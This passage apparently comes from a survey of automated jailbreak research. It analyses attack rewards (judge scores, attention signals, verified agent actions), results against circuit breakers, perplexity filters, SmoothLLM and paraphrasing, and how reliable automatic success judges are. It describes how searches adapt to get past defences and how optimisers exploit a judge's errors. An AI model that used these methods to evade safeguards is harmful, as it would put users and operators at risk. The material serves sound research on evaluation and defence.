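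### Rewarding the average verdict of a judge

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* compares a fixed opening with a judge's score. The aim is to find the prompt *x* with the highest average score over the replies *y* that the target gives to it:

*J*(*x*) = average of *r*(*y*) over replies *y* drawn from *p*(*y* | *x*)

If the score *r* is the probability that a reply is harmful, *J* is the probability of drawing a harmful reply. No one can calculate this average exactly, because the number of possible replies is astronomical. The method, which takes its name from an algorithm of 1992, estimates how *J* changes with the prompt from a few samples, using the identity

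gradient of *J* = average of *r*(*y*) × gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Each log-probability is the same quantity that GCG computes for its fixed opening. The judge only supplies a weight, so the attacker needs the judge's scores but not its gradients.

One round has four steps:

1. The target produces a few replies to the current prompt.
2. The judge scores each reply.
3. The program compares each score with the others and turns the difference into a weight.
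4. The search changes the prompt to make replies with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

For *K* replies with scores *r*₁ to *r*_*K*, the weight of reply *i* is

*wᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (0.1 + sum of the other scores) / *K*

Suppose the pancake chatbot gives three replies, which a judge scores 0.9 (most of the recipe), 0.1 (a refusal) and 0.2 (a vague hint). Their weights are about 0.77, −0.30 and −0.17, so the search moves towards the first reply and away from the other two. The constant 0.1 matters when all the scores are equal. If all three replies score 0, each has a weight of about −0.03, and the search moves away from all of them. Without the constant, the weights would be zero and the search would stall, as GRPO does with a binary reward.

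Moving away from refusals gives the search no specific direction, so the researchers use more than random samples. They use up to four replies: the usual agreeing opening with a continuation, one random reply, the greedy reply (made of the most likely token at each step), and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The agreeing opening always scores at least 0.5, whatever the judge's verdict, so the old objective remains part of the new one and guides the search until the target produces something harmful.

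Nearly all of the judge's scores were 0 or 1, so the researchers also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply to get a more graded signal.

They tested the objective with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that lets each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens and rounds the blends to real tokens. The targets date from 2023 and 2024. The figures are success rates on 200 requests, by the HarmBench judge:

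| Target | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judge reward did better in all ten pairings, and the researchers left the other settings of each search almost unchanged. This is stronger evidence about the reward than either similarity study provides. However, the two sides did not use equal computing time, and a GCG step with the judge reward took about nine times as long on average as an ordinary GCG step. The researchers therefore also ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps instead of 500, and on Llama 3 the judge reward still did better for most running times.

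In further tests on Llama 3, adding a random reply to the fixed opening, and then a continuation of the opening, left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the most likely harmful reply found so far raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%. The gain therefore came mostly from letting the search target harmful replies the model was already likely to give.

The new objective was also more useful for choosing among candidate prompts than for proposing them. When the researchers generated GCG's candidates at random instead of with the gradient, and used the new objective to choose among them, the search beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. The attack was also strong when they generated candidates with GCG's old gradient and used the new objective only to choose among them.

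#### The circuit-breaker result

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports in its abstract that the new objective raised attack success against circuit breakers from 2% to 50%. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. For the 50% result, the researchers also replaced the usual opening with harmful replies from earlier successful attacks on the undefended model, and they counted only requests on which those attacks had succeeded. With the usual opening and the full set of requests, success rose from 2% to 23%.

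A second matched comparison used openings selected by the method of Zhu and colleagues:

| Target and opening | Fixed-reply objective | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, usual opening | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3, selected opening | 70% | 81% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers, usual opening | 2% | 23% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers, selected opening | 14% | 48% |

On undefended Llama 3, a better opening reduced the judge reward's lead from 38 points to 11. The two improvements partly overlap there, since each keeps the search from relying on an opening that the model does not follow up. Against circuit breakers, a better opening increased the lead from 21 points to 34, so the judge reward helped in a way that better openings could not. The researchers note that the defended model often begins to stutter late in its replies, so the success rate overstates how useful some of these successes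 are to an attacker.

#### Training on the examiner

In the GCG experiments, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the results. The PGD experiments used a smaller judge for the reward, so its scores can be compared with the test judge's. For replies of up to 128 tokens, the success rate measured by the smaller judge was on average 3 percentage points higher than the test judge's when the search targeted the fixed opening, and 13 points higher when it used the judge reward. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate with the judge reward was 96% by the smaller judge and 70% by the test judge. Some of the apparent success was therefore specific to the judge used for the reward.

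The judge reward's advantage over the fixed opening is smaller under the test judge. At 128 tokens, the judge reward still did better on four of the five targets but did worse on Llama 3, 48% to 55%. At 512 tokens, the length used for the main results, it did better on all five. GCG's larger gains were not checked this way, so they may contain more of this error.

### Graded, binary and attention-based rewards on a reasoning model

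Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, returned to the edit-picking search with a newer kind of target, one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their policy chooses among 17 edits and has up to five attempts per request. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, they kept the edits, the learning algorithm and the training budget and changed only the reward. Two further runs removed the learned choice of edits:

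| Attacker | Success | Average edits to success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention reward | 96% | 1.71 |
| Judge's score from 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| Binary success | 82% | 3.10 |
| One fixed edit | 74% | 2.80 |
| Random edits | 64% | 4.53 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in reward density, assuming that both rewards use the same judge's verdicts. Training with the graded score gave a success rate six points higher and required fewer edits. But that difference in success rate is small, since its standard error would be about four points if the test had 150 requests. Each row also appears to come from a single training run.

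The analysis of stalled learning also predicts a small gap here. Random edits already succeeded on 64% of requests within five attempts, so an attacker with a binary reward would have had plenty of successes to learn from. In the same table, going from random edits to a policy trained on a binary reward added 18 points, three times as much as grading the reward did.

The best reward in the table is based on the model's attention, the numerical weight it gives to earlier words as it writes its answer, rather than on the reply itself. Lin and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to harmful words in the prompt and, separately, in the model's reasoning. In 100 attempts that they labelled by hand, successful attacks tended to have a low share in the prompt and a high share in the reasoning. They fitted a straight line that separated the 42 successes from the 58 failures. The reward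 is a new attempt's distance from that line, positive on the side of the successes.

The attention reward beat the judge's score by eight points, even though GPT-4 both supplied that score and decided the final result, which should have favoured the attacker trained on it. This makes the lead more convincing than it would be if a separate judge had decided the result. But the attention reward needed access to the target's internals and 100 labelled attempts on that same model, while the other two rewards needed neither. The experiment shows that a signal from inside the model can guide the search well, but not that it would outperform a judge trained on the same 100 labels.

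### Adding a graded term to verified success

All the rewards so far estimate success from text. When the target is an agent that can use tools, a program can check success directly. For example, if the pancake chatbot can send email, its system log records whether it sent the recipe file to a stranger, regardless of what its reply says.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker in simulated workplaces of this kind. The attacker has no tools and can only talk to an agent that does. Their reward is

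*R* = (verified success + shaping) × quitting penalty × refusal penalty × gibberish penalty

Verified success is 1 if the agent carried out the forbidden action and 0 otherwise. For the shaping term, a language model scores how coherent the attacker's strategy was from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. The penalties multiply the reward by 0.4 if the agent ends the conversation, by 0.5 if the judge detects a refusal, and by as little as 0.1 if the attacker writes gibberish.

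The full reward produced a 67.0% success rate on the hardest held-out tasks, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. Without the shaping term, the rate was 58.5%, and the attacker also did worse against other models. Neither attacker could gain from a judge's errors, because the environment determines whether an attack succeeded. This makes the final test the fairest in any of these studies.

Removing the shaping score also disables the refusal penalty for failed attempts, because the penalty multiplies a reward that is now 0. With shaping, a failed attempt with a score of 0.6 earns 0.6 if the agent did not refuse and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it did. Without shaping, both earn 0, so the attacker's reward for a failure no longer reflects the judge's assessment of its strategy or whether the agent refused. The drop of 8.5 points measures the loss of all grading among failures, and the coherence score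 may account for only part of it.

Without shaping, the binary reward alone raised success from 1.7% to 58.5%, which is 87% of the full gain. Nellessen and Kachman also ran half of each training batch against an easier version of the agent, which was not instructed to be vigilant about security. Early successes against this version could have given the attacker something to learn from and kept training from stalling at the low starting rate. Their ablation kept this mixture, so the benefit of shaping could be much larger without the easier agent.

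## Tests of fluent prompts against perplexity filters

ASTPrompter's reward includes a perplexity term that favors fluent prompts, and removing it more than doubled the toxicity of the replies. Fluency can still be worth rewarding because the target may be behind a perplexity filter, which computes a prompt's perplexity under a reference model and blocks the prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless prompts, so an attack's success rate under a filter is hard to interpret without the filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it blocks.

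Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block mostly harmless prompts. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, a filter with a 0.5% false-positive rate blocks about 5,000 harmless prompts. Even if it also catches every attack, 98% of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

### The 2023 filters

Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed one of the first perplexity filters in 2023. According to Pratap and colleagues, nearly 90% of the GCG strings in that study had a perplexity above 1,000, and a threshold near that value worked best. The threshold also flagged some harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that uses both a prompt's length and its perplexity. The misspelled film sentence in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* has a perplexity of 1,045, which shows that ordinary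 text can cross such a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their method fails on attacks written by people.

GCG's strings usually have perplexities far above a filter's threshold. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured average perplexities of about 18,000 for suffixes optimised on Gemma, 30,000 for Llama and 689,000 for Qwen. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 stopped GCG but missed suffixes that were more fluent.

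*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested whether GCG could adapt to a filter, and found that its success rate fell when it also had to keep perplexity low. Across three suffix lengths, average success ranged from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts that passed a windowed filter ranged from 17% to 32%. The same length was best on both measures, so the attack's settings may explain part of the apparent conflict between fluency and success.

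### COLD-Attack under three defences

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four existing attacks on Llama 3 8B, using 100 requests. Only COLD-Attack has a fluency term in its loss. The others are GCG, its variant I-GCG, and GCG with openings selected by the *AdvPrefix* method.

The filter scores a prompt by the highest perplexity of any three-token window. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of scores on clean text, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1% on similar text. The tests also covered two defences that do not measure perplexity. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the replies. The paraphrase defence has another model reword the prompt before the target reads it.

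| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| GCG with selected openings | 25% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

COLD-Attack kept about three quarters of its success under the perplexity filter, while the other three attacks lost all of theirs. Its fluency gave it no visible advantage against the other two defences. Xiu and colleagues conclude that fluency is necessary but not sufficient. The table supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary", because GCG, which has no fluency term, did slightly better than COLD-Attack against paraphrasing.

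The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fluency term, because COLD-Attack also searches differently from GCG. It optimises a continuous version of the suffix, then converts it to tokens. A cleaner test would run COLD-Attack with and without the term. Xiu and colleagues also limited every attack to 300 iterations, while COLD-Attack's default is 2,000, so the absolute rates are probably too low.

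The results without a defence also don't clearly show that fluency makes attacks less effective. COLD-Attack did worse than GCG on Llama 3, but it averaged 47% over four targets, compared with 25.5% for GCG.

Xiu and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 87% of requests under the perplexity filter and on 98% or more under the other defences. Its default loss contains a fluency term too, but the attack also uses much shorter suffixes and repeatedly chooses new target replies. It obtains those replies with the defence in place, so it can adapt to what the defence lets through. Any of these differences could explain its lead.

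### The same prompts under three detectors

Mura and colleagues compared detectors as well as attacks, using 159 requests from HarmBench and 13 target models. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. That is only three prompts, so the true rate at which each detector flags harmless prompts could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 1.5%.

One detector averages perplexity over the whole prompt. The other two take the maximum over ten-token windows, one using the target itself as the reference model and the other a separate model. These are the average success rates over the 13 targets, counting only prompts that passed the detector:

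| Attack | No detector | Whole-prompt average | Windowed maximum, target as reference | Windowed maximum, separate reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| SAA | 54% | 54% | 19% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 29% | 29% | 26% | 0% |
| LatentBreak | 42% | 29% | about 40% | 39% |

SAA combines a long, hand-written template with a short suffix found by random search. The whole-prompt average missed all of its successful prompts because some 500 tokens of fluent template diluted about 25 unusual ones. The windowed maximum missed about 1% of the prompts with one reference model and about 35% with the other. The prompts' measured stealth therefore depended on the detector, even though all three detectors had the same nominal false-positive rate.

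The separate reference model was a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Its extra training may lead it to assign higher perplexity to jailbreak templates for reasons unrelated to fluency. That could explain why the filter caught every successful AutoDAN prompt when it used this model, but caught none for most targets when the target served as its own reference.

LatentBreak, the researchers' own attack, lost little of its success under either windowed detector, even though its score has no perplexity term. The attack replaces words in the request with near-synonyms. Its score measures how close the target's internal representation of the prompt is to that of harmless prompts, and a language model checks that the intent is unchanged. The prompts are fluent because of how the search builds its candidates, as in the searches described earlier that sample from a language model. Mura and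 colleagues suggest that adding a perplexity penalty could help further, but about 92% of the successful prompts already passed the strictest windowed detector, which leaves little room for improvement.

The detector that averages perplexity over the whole prompt caught more of LatentBreak's prompts than the windowed detectors did. Short prompts tend to have higher average perplexity, and LatentBreak's are only slightly longer than the original requests on most targets. With Gemma-7B, this detector blocked every successful LatentBreak prompt, but it also blocked every unmodified request that had succeeded, so it was evidently stopping ordinary short sentences.

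Readable prompts can also fail a windowed test. PAIR's average success rate across four targets fell from 47% to 15% under the windowed detector with the separate reference. Mura and colleagues attribute this to local spikes in perplexity in long, wordy prompts. PAIR's prompts were more than six times as long as the original requests, so the detector had many more windows in which to find a spike.

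The same problem affects long harmless prompts. Suppose a filter flags 0.5% of harmless 20-token prompts. If each 20-token stretch of a longer prompt has the same independent chance of being flagged, the filter flags 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9% of harmless 200-token prompts. The false-positive rate for users who write long prompts can therefore be much higher than a single overall rate suggests.

#### What else the search rewards

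Mura and colleagues also ran their word-replacement search with the score GCG uses, the probability that the target begins its reply by agreeing. They kept their method of suggesting synonyms and their check on intent. Across 50 requests and seven targets, average success was 17% with this score and 49% with the original. Unmodified requests succeeded 9% of the time.

Both searches were restricted to natural rewordings, so how much that restriction reduces success depends on what else the search rewards. This fits Lian and colleagues' argument that fluency conflicts with success mainly when the search requires the response to begin with one exact opening. Results from a search that combines a perplexity penalty with the target-likelihood objective may therefore overstate how much fluency reduces success.

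### Trimming a pool of attacks

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*. They pooled the prompts from four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, measured their perplexity with Qwen2.5-7B and removed the 20% with the highest scores. This left 213 of GCG's prompts and 1,038 of AutoDAN's.

Each attack contributed 1,040 prompts, so the cut removed 832 of 4,160 prompts, and 827 of those came from GCG. The separation between GCG and the other three attacks is nearly perfect. But at least 208 of GCG's prompts would have survived the cut even if all of them had ranked above every other prompt. The 213 that did survive are therefore not evidence that a fifth of GCG's prompts would pass a real filter.

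The test also gives no false-positive rate, because the pool contained no harmless prompts. It therefore can't show how many ordinary users' prompts would be blocked by a threshold strict enough to catch AutoDAN. Of the surviving prompts, 28.6% of GCG's and 40.4% of AutoDAN's had succeeded, but Nahin and colleagues judged success by refusal keywords, which can misclassify responses.

AutoDAN's survival is consistent with Mura and colleagues' result for perplexity averaged over the whole prompt, but not with their result for the maximum perplexity across windows, measured with a separate reference model. Filtering prompts by their overall perplexity therefore gives little evidence of how AutoDAN would do against a better detector.

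Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a similar result. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against a beam search that produced unreadable text, but poorly against an attack that produced readable text.

### Natural-language attacks in the 2026 audit

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences against attacks in ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and added some of their own. Most of the prompts relied on role-play, invented scenarios or rewording. They tested the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

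A perplexity detector that uses ten-token windows scored the prompts at five thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks.

The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds. The evidence about the detector therefore comes from 100 prompts, all of which passed. Granite 4.1 accounts for 260 of the 346 successes, and two other models had none.

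The detector never fired, possibly because its thresholds were too high, and Pratap and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it. Lowering the thresholds would not help, though, because the attacks' perplexities were no higher than those of harmless prompts. Any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also block most harmless prompts.

The success rates are less reliable than the detection result. Since the detector flagged nothing, success should have been about the same with and without it, but it fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. The paper also describes 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic", although none of them scored above the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with a detector that flagged nothing.

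#### A limit of the detector

Fluent prompts passed the filter and many of them worked, but this does not by itself support rewarding low perplexity, because no search had optimised these prompts against the filter. They had low perplexity because they were written in ordinary English. A moving story from a customer of the cooking site about a grandmother who used to make the house pancakes passes the filter for the same reason as any other customer's message.

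The audit shows that attacks can succeed with low-perplexity prompts, and that a filter that measures only perplexity cannot separate these attacks from normal use. It does not measure the value of a perplexity reward. To do that, researchers would have to run the same search with and without the reward and count how many successful prompts passed the filter each time.

#### The other five defences

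The other defences did little better. Average attack success was 13.3% with no defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% under the five defences tested on single prompts, including the perplexity filter. SmoothLLM, which had reduced COLD-Attack's success to 1%, raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. It changes a few characters in the prompt, which can break a fragile suffix but leaves the meaning of a story intact. Pratap and colleagues suggest that these changes can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

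The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. In tests on attacks that spread a request over four turns, it raised an alarm slightly less often when the attack succeeded (12.1% of 2,526 conversations) than when it failed (15.1%).

Results in the single-prompt tests varied much more between models than between defences. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

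### A shared fluency budget

Attacks are hard to compare fairly when each paper uses its own reference model and threshold. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) proposed giving every attack the same perplexity limit. They based it on counts of word fragments in real text instead of a neural network's predictions.

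An N-gram is a sequence of *N* tokens. They used pairs, or bigrams, counted in a collection of a trillion tokens that includes books, web pages, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. The probability that token *b* follows token *a* is

*P*(*b* | *a*) = (number of times *a* is followed by *b*) / (number of times *a* occurs)

They add one to each count, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a very low probability instead of zero. An eight-token window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

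PPL = (product of 1/*P* over the seven pairs)^(1/7)

A prompt stays within the budget if every such window has a perplexity below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this value so that 99.9% of natural text passes. This threshold is much higher than those for language models because a bigram model predicts each token from only the previous one, which gives most text a high perplexity.

If each pair in a window has a probability of one in 1,000, the window's perplexity is 1,000. If two of the seven pairs instead never occur in the collection and have smoothed probabilities of one in 100 million, the perplexity rises to about 27,000, and the window still passes. With three such pairs, it is about 139,000, and the window fails. The budget therefore allows an occasional strange pair but not a run of them. Anyone can also look up which pairs caused a failure, which is much harder with a neural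 network's perplexity.

The threat model also specifies a single message, a protective system prompt and a record of the computation used. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to the budget, typically by discarding candidates that exceeded it. In terms of reward design, they treated fluency as a constraint and did not let the search trade it for success. These are the average success rates over ten target models:

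| Attack | Original attack, no budget | Adapted to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PRS (template and random search) | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (beam search of Sadasivan and colleagues) | 10% | 10% |

The budget lowered the attacks' average success rates by zero to seven percentage points. The largest drop was for PRS on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 63%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, and PRS remained far ahead of attacks designed to produce fluent text.

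The adaptation is crucial because the filter stopped the original versions of PRS and GCG almost completely. A test without adaptation would probably have ranked PAIR above PRS. Mura and colleagues, who call PRS "SAA", found that their strictest detector cut its success from 54% to 1%, but they tested prompts optimised without regard to the filter. The detectors and sets of targets differ between the two tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 1% clearly doesn't show what PRS could achieve after adapting.

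Boreiko and colleagues criticise the 2023 adaptive tests for the same reason, saying that they used weak attacks on models without safety training and so gave a false sense of security. But their own filter blocks only 0.1% of natural text, which leaves attackers more room than blocking 1% would. It also considers only pairs of tokens, so it will accept many sentences that no person would write. The small effect in the table therefore understates how much requiring real fluency would weaken these attacks.

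Other searches suggest that making prompts fluent need not greatly reduce their success. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) produced prompts with perplexities close to those of ordinary text, and they were at least as successful as every other attack it compared. However, it did not test them against a perplexity filter.

### Layering filters

A perplexity filter can still be worthwhile because it adds so little computation. Google DeepMind's researchers note that a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt, so the filter may add none if the target model also serves as the reference model. The filter stops attackers who reuse published suffixes and forces others to search under a perplexity constraint.

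Adding a second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two independent filters each stop 90% of garbled prompts and no fluent ones. Together they stop 99% of garbled prompts but still no fluent ones, and their false positives add up. Combining a perplexity filter with SmoothLLM is close to this case, because both work well against fragile, unnatural strings and both failed against the prompts in Pratap and colleagues' audit.

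A classifier that reads the target's reply is a better complement, since the forbidden content has to appear there however the attacker words the prompt. *Logit-Gap Steering* tested the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on replies to prompts with three kinds of suffix. Averaged over 13 models, the attack success rate within eight tries fell from 54% to 6% for random suffixes, from 65% to 9% for GCG suffixes and from 77% to 18% for the paper's own. The classifier blocked about the same share of replies, 52% to 56%, for every kind of suffix.

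Pratap and colleagues' audit cannot confirm this for attacks written by people, because it used the same classifier, Llama Guard, to decide which attacks had succeeded. A Llama Guard filter on replies would have caught those successes almost by definition.

The kind of adaptation that restored PRS's success can also target a response classifier. A search can include the classifier's verdict in its reward to favour replies the classifier accepts, just as it can discard prompts that exceed a perplexity limit. To evaluate a combination of filters, defenders therefore need to test it with a search that receives feedback from the whole combination, and measure the combination's false positives on the same traffic.

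## Comparisons of automatic success scores with human labels

Like the faulty keyword test, an accurate judge can mislead a search when successes are rare. Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 prompts on the pancake chatbot and 100 of them obtain the recipe. A judge that accepts 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures rewards 90 prompts that worked and 198 that didn't. The judge labels about 98% of the replies correctly, but more than two thirds of the prompts the search keeps are ones that failed.

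Later rounds of a search can compound a judge's errors, because these errors usually have a cause, such as a style of reply that the judge mislabels. Unlike random errors, they recur when the attacker writes similar prompts, and the search then favours prompts that draw that style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from ordinary prompt optimisation in which the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords and the optimiser learned to wrap every answer in boilerplate full of them. The judge had matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases that the researchers used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A judge's agreement with people on one set of replies may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the replies a search will produce.

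### StrongREJECT and its human-label study

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score for how useful a reply is to the attacker. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

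Suppose the pancake chatbot lists plausible ingredients but leaves out most of the quantities, and the judge gives it 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. The score is (3 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales. As a reward, the StrongREJECT score is dense among replies that engage with the request, but it gives every refusal the same value, so learning can still stall.

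To test the score, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies to 60 forbidden requests under 17 jailbreaks. Three of the targets were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 70B. Few of the jailbreaks worked on them, so the researchers added Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Five people rated each reply, and the median, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the true score. The last column compares the ranking of the jailbreaks by each automatic score with the ranking by people, for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

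| Automatic score | Average excess over human score | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness prompt | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| Judge from PAIR | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

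Keyword scores correlated negatively with human ratings, so the jailbreaks with the best keyword scores tended to be the ones people rated worst. Yet keyword scores ranked target models fairly well in the study by Helm and colleagues, so a test that is adequate for comparing models can still be misleading for comparing attacks.

An average error can make a scoring method look more accurate than it is. The moderation classifier had an error of 0.197 overall but 0.761 on replies that people rated above zero. The overall figure was much smaller because the classifier gave low scores to nearly everything, and the published averages imply that people rated about three quarters of the replies at zero. StrongREJECT's average also depends on those easy cases. On the replies above zero, its error was 0.196, not far below the GPT-4 prompt's 0.212. Its main advantage was in recognising worthless replies,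 to which it gave an average score of 0.039. This ability matters more in a reward because most of the candidates in a hard search are failures.

Souly and colleagues also asked why earlier scores overstated jailbreak success so much. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests that a model would answer without them, so that only the quality of the answers could change. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers to forbidden requests and GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary exam questions. A keyword reward would therefore have pushed a search towards prompts that make the target less able to answer. This result may not hold for current models. Timm and colleagues, whose 2026 leaderboard appears below, cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

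*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a smaller comparison from the same year, found a similar pattern when it checked three scores against human verdicts on one attack. Its reported percentages are consistent with 23 successes and 73 failures among 96 requests. If those counts are right, the keyword test accepted 8 of the 23 successes and 16 of the 73 failures, while a language-model judge accepted 15 and 6. Two thirds of the replies that passed the keyword test were therefore failures, and the test rejected most of the successes.

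### Three scores on eight attacks

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the choice of score changes the ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 requests each. They scored the results with refusal keywords, with a classifier that its developers had trained on human preferences between replies, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. That judge counted a reply as a success if it scored above 0.5. These are the averages over the three targets:

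| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

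Translation ranks first of the eight attacks by keyword score and by classifier score, but last by judge score. The keyword and judge rankings have a correlation of about −0.46, close to the −0.39 that Souly and colleagues found between keywords and human labels.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone does not show which score is wrong. Two scores may define success differently, or share a definition and make different errors. For translation, they could settle the question by reading the replies. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 were the back-translations mentioned earlier, which fail under any definition that requires an answer. They had no such check for DeepInception. Its replies are science fiction, and the classifier's zero could mean either that the classifier misses harmful content inside a story or that the judge rates stories too highly.

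The three columns also differ in how they handle attacks that produced several replies per request. The keyword test counted a success if any reply passed, the judge column used the highest score, and the classifier was given only one reply, chosen by a separate program. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasion prompts, so that attack's first place in the last column is less certain than translation's last place.

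### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts affects the success rate as much as the score does. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, although the attack has not improved. The same formula gives the rate of false successes under a stopping rule like RLbreaker's. If the automatic score wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successes, the chance of a false success reaches 39.5% after 50 failed attempts.

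Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, without any attack, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. With a single attempt per request, the success rate had been zero by all three scores. With 100 attempts, it was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the judge. An informal reading of the replies gave a rate of about 42%.

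If that reading is right, very few errors by the judge would have been enough to bring the score to 50%. Suppose 29 of the 50 requests never drew a real success and the judge wrongly counted four of them as successes. A false-positive rate of about 0.15% per reply would be enough, since the chance of at least one false positive in 100 replies is then 1 − 0.9985^100 ≈ 0.14, or about four in 29. A test on a few hundred labelled replies could not reliably distinguish a judge with that error rate from a perfect one. However, the reading was subjective, and the judge may also have missed some successes.

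The formula overstates the gain when requests differ in difficulty. With one reply per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests against Vicuna. If every request had the same 32% chance, five replies would raise the rate to about 85%, but the observed rate was 66%, presumably because the attack hardly ever works on some requests. In the same experiment, Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. Its success rate fell from 64% to 16%, which moved it from above DeepInception's one-reply rate to below it, with the judge unchanged. A fair comparison of two rewards should therefore also give the judge the same number of replies to choose from for each.

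### Recent comparisons with human labels

Nguyen and colleagues did not test their judge against independent labels. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six evaluators against such labels on two sets of replies, including StrongREJECT with a related judge model. JailbreakQR has 400 replies from four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini and leaves out plain refusals. Five of the evaluators need a general-purpose language model as judge, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their procedures.

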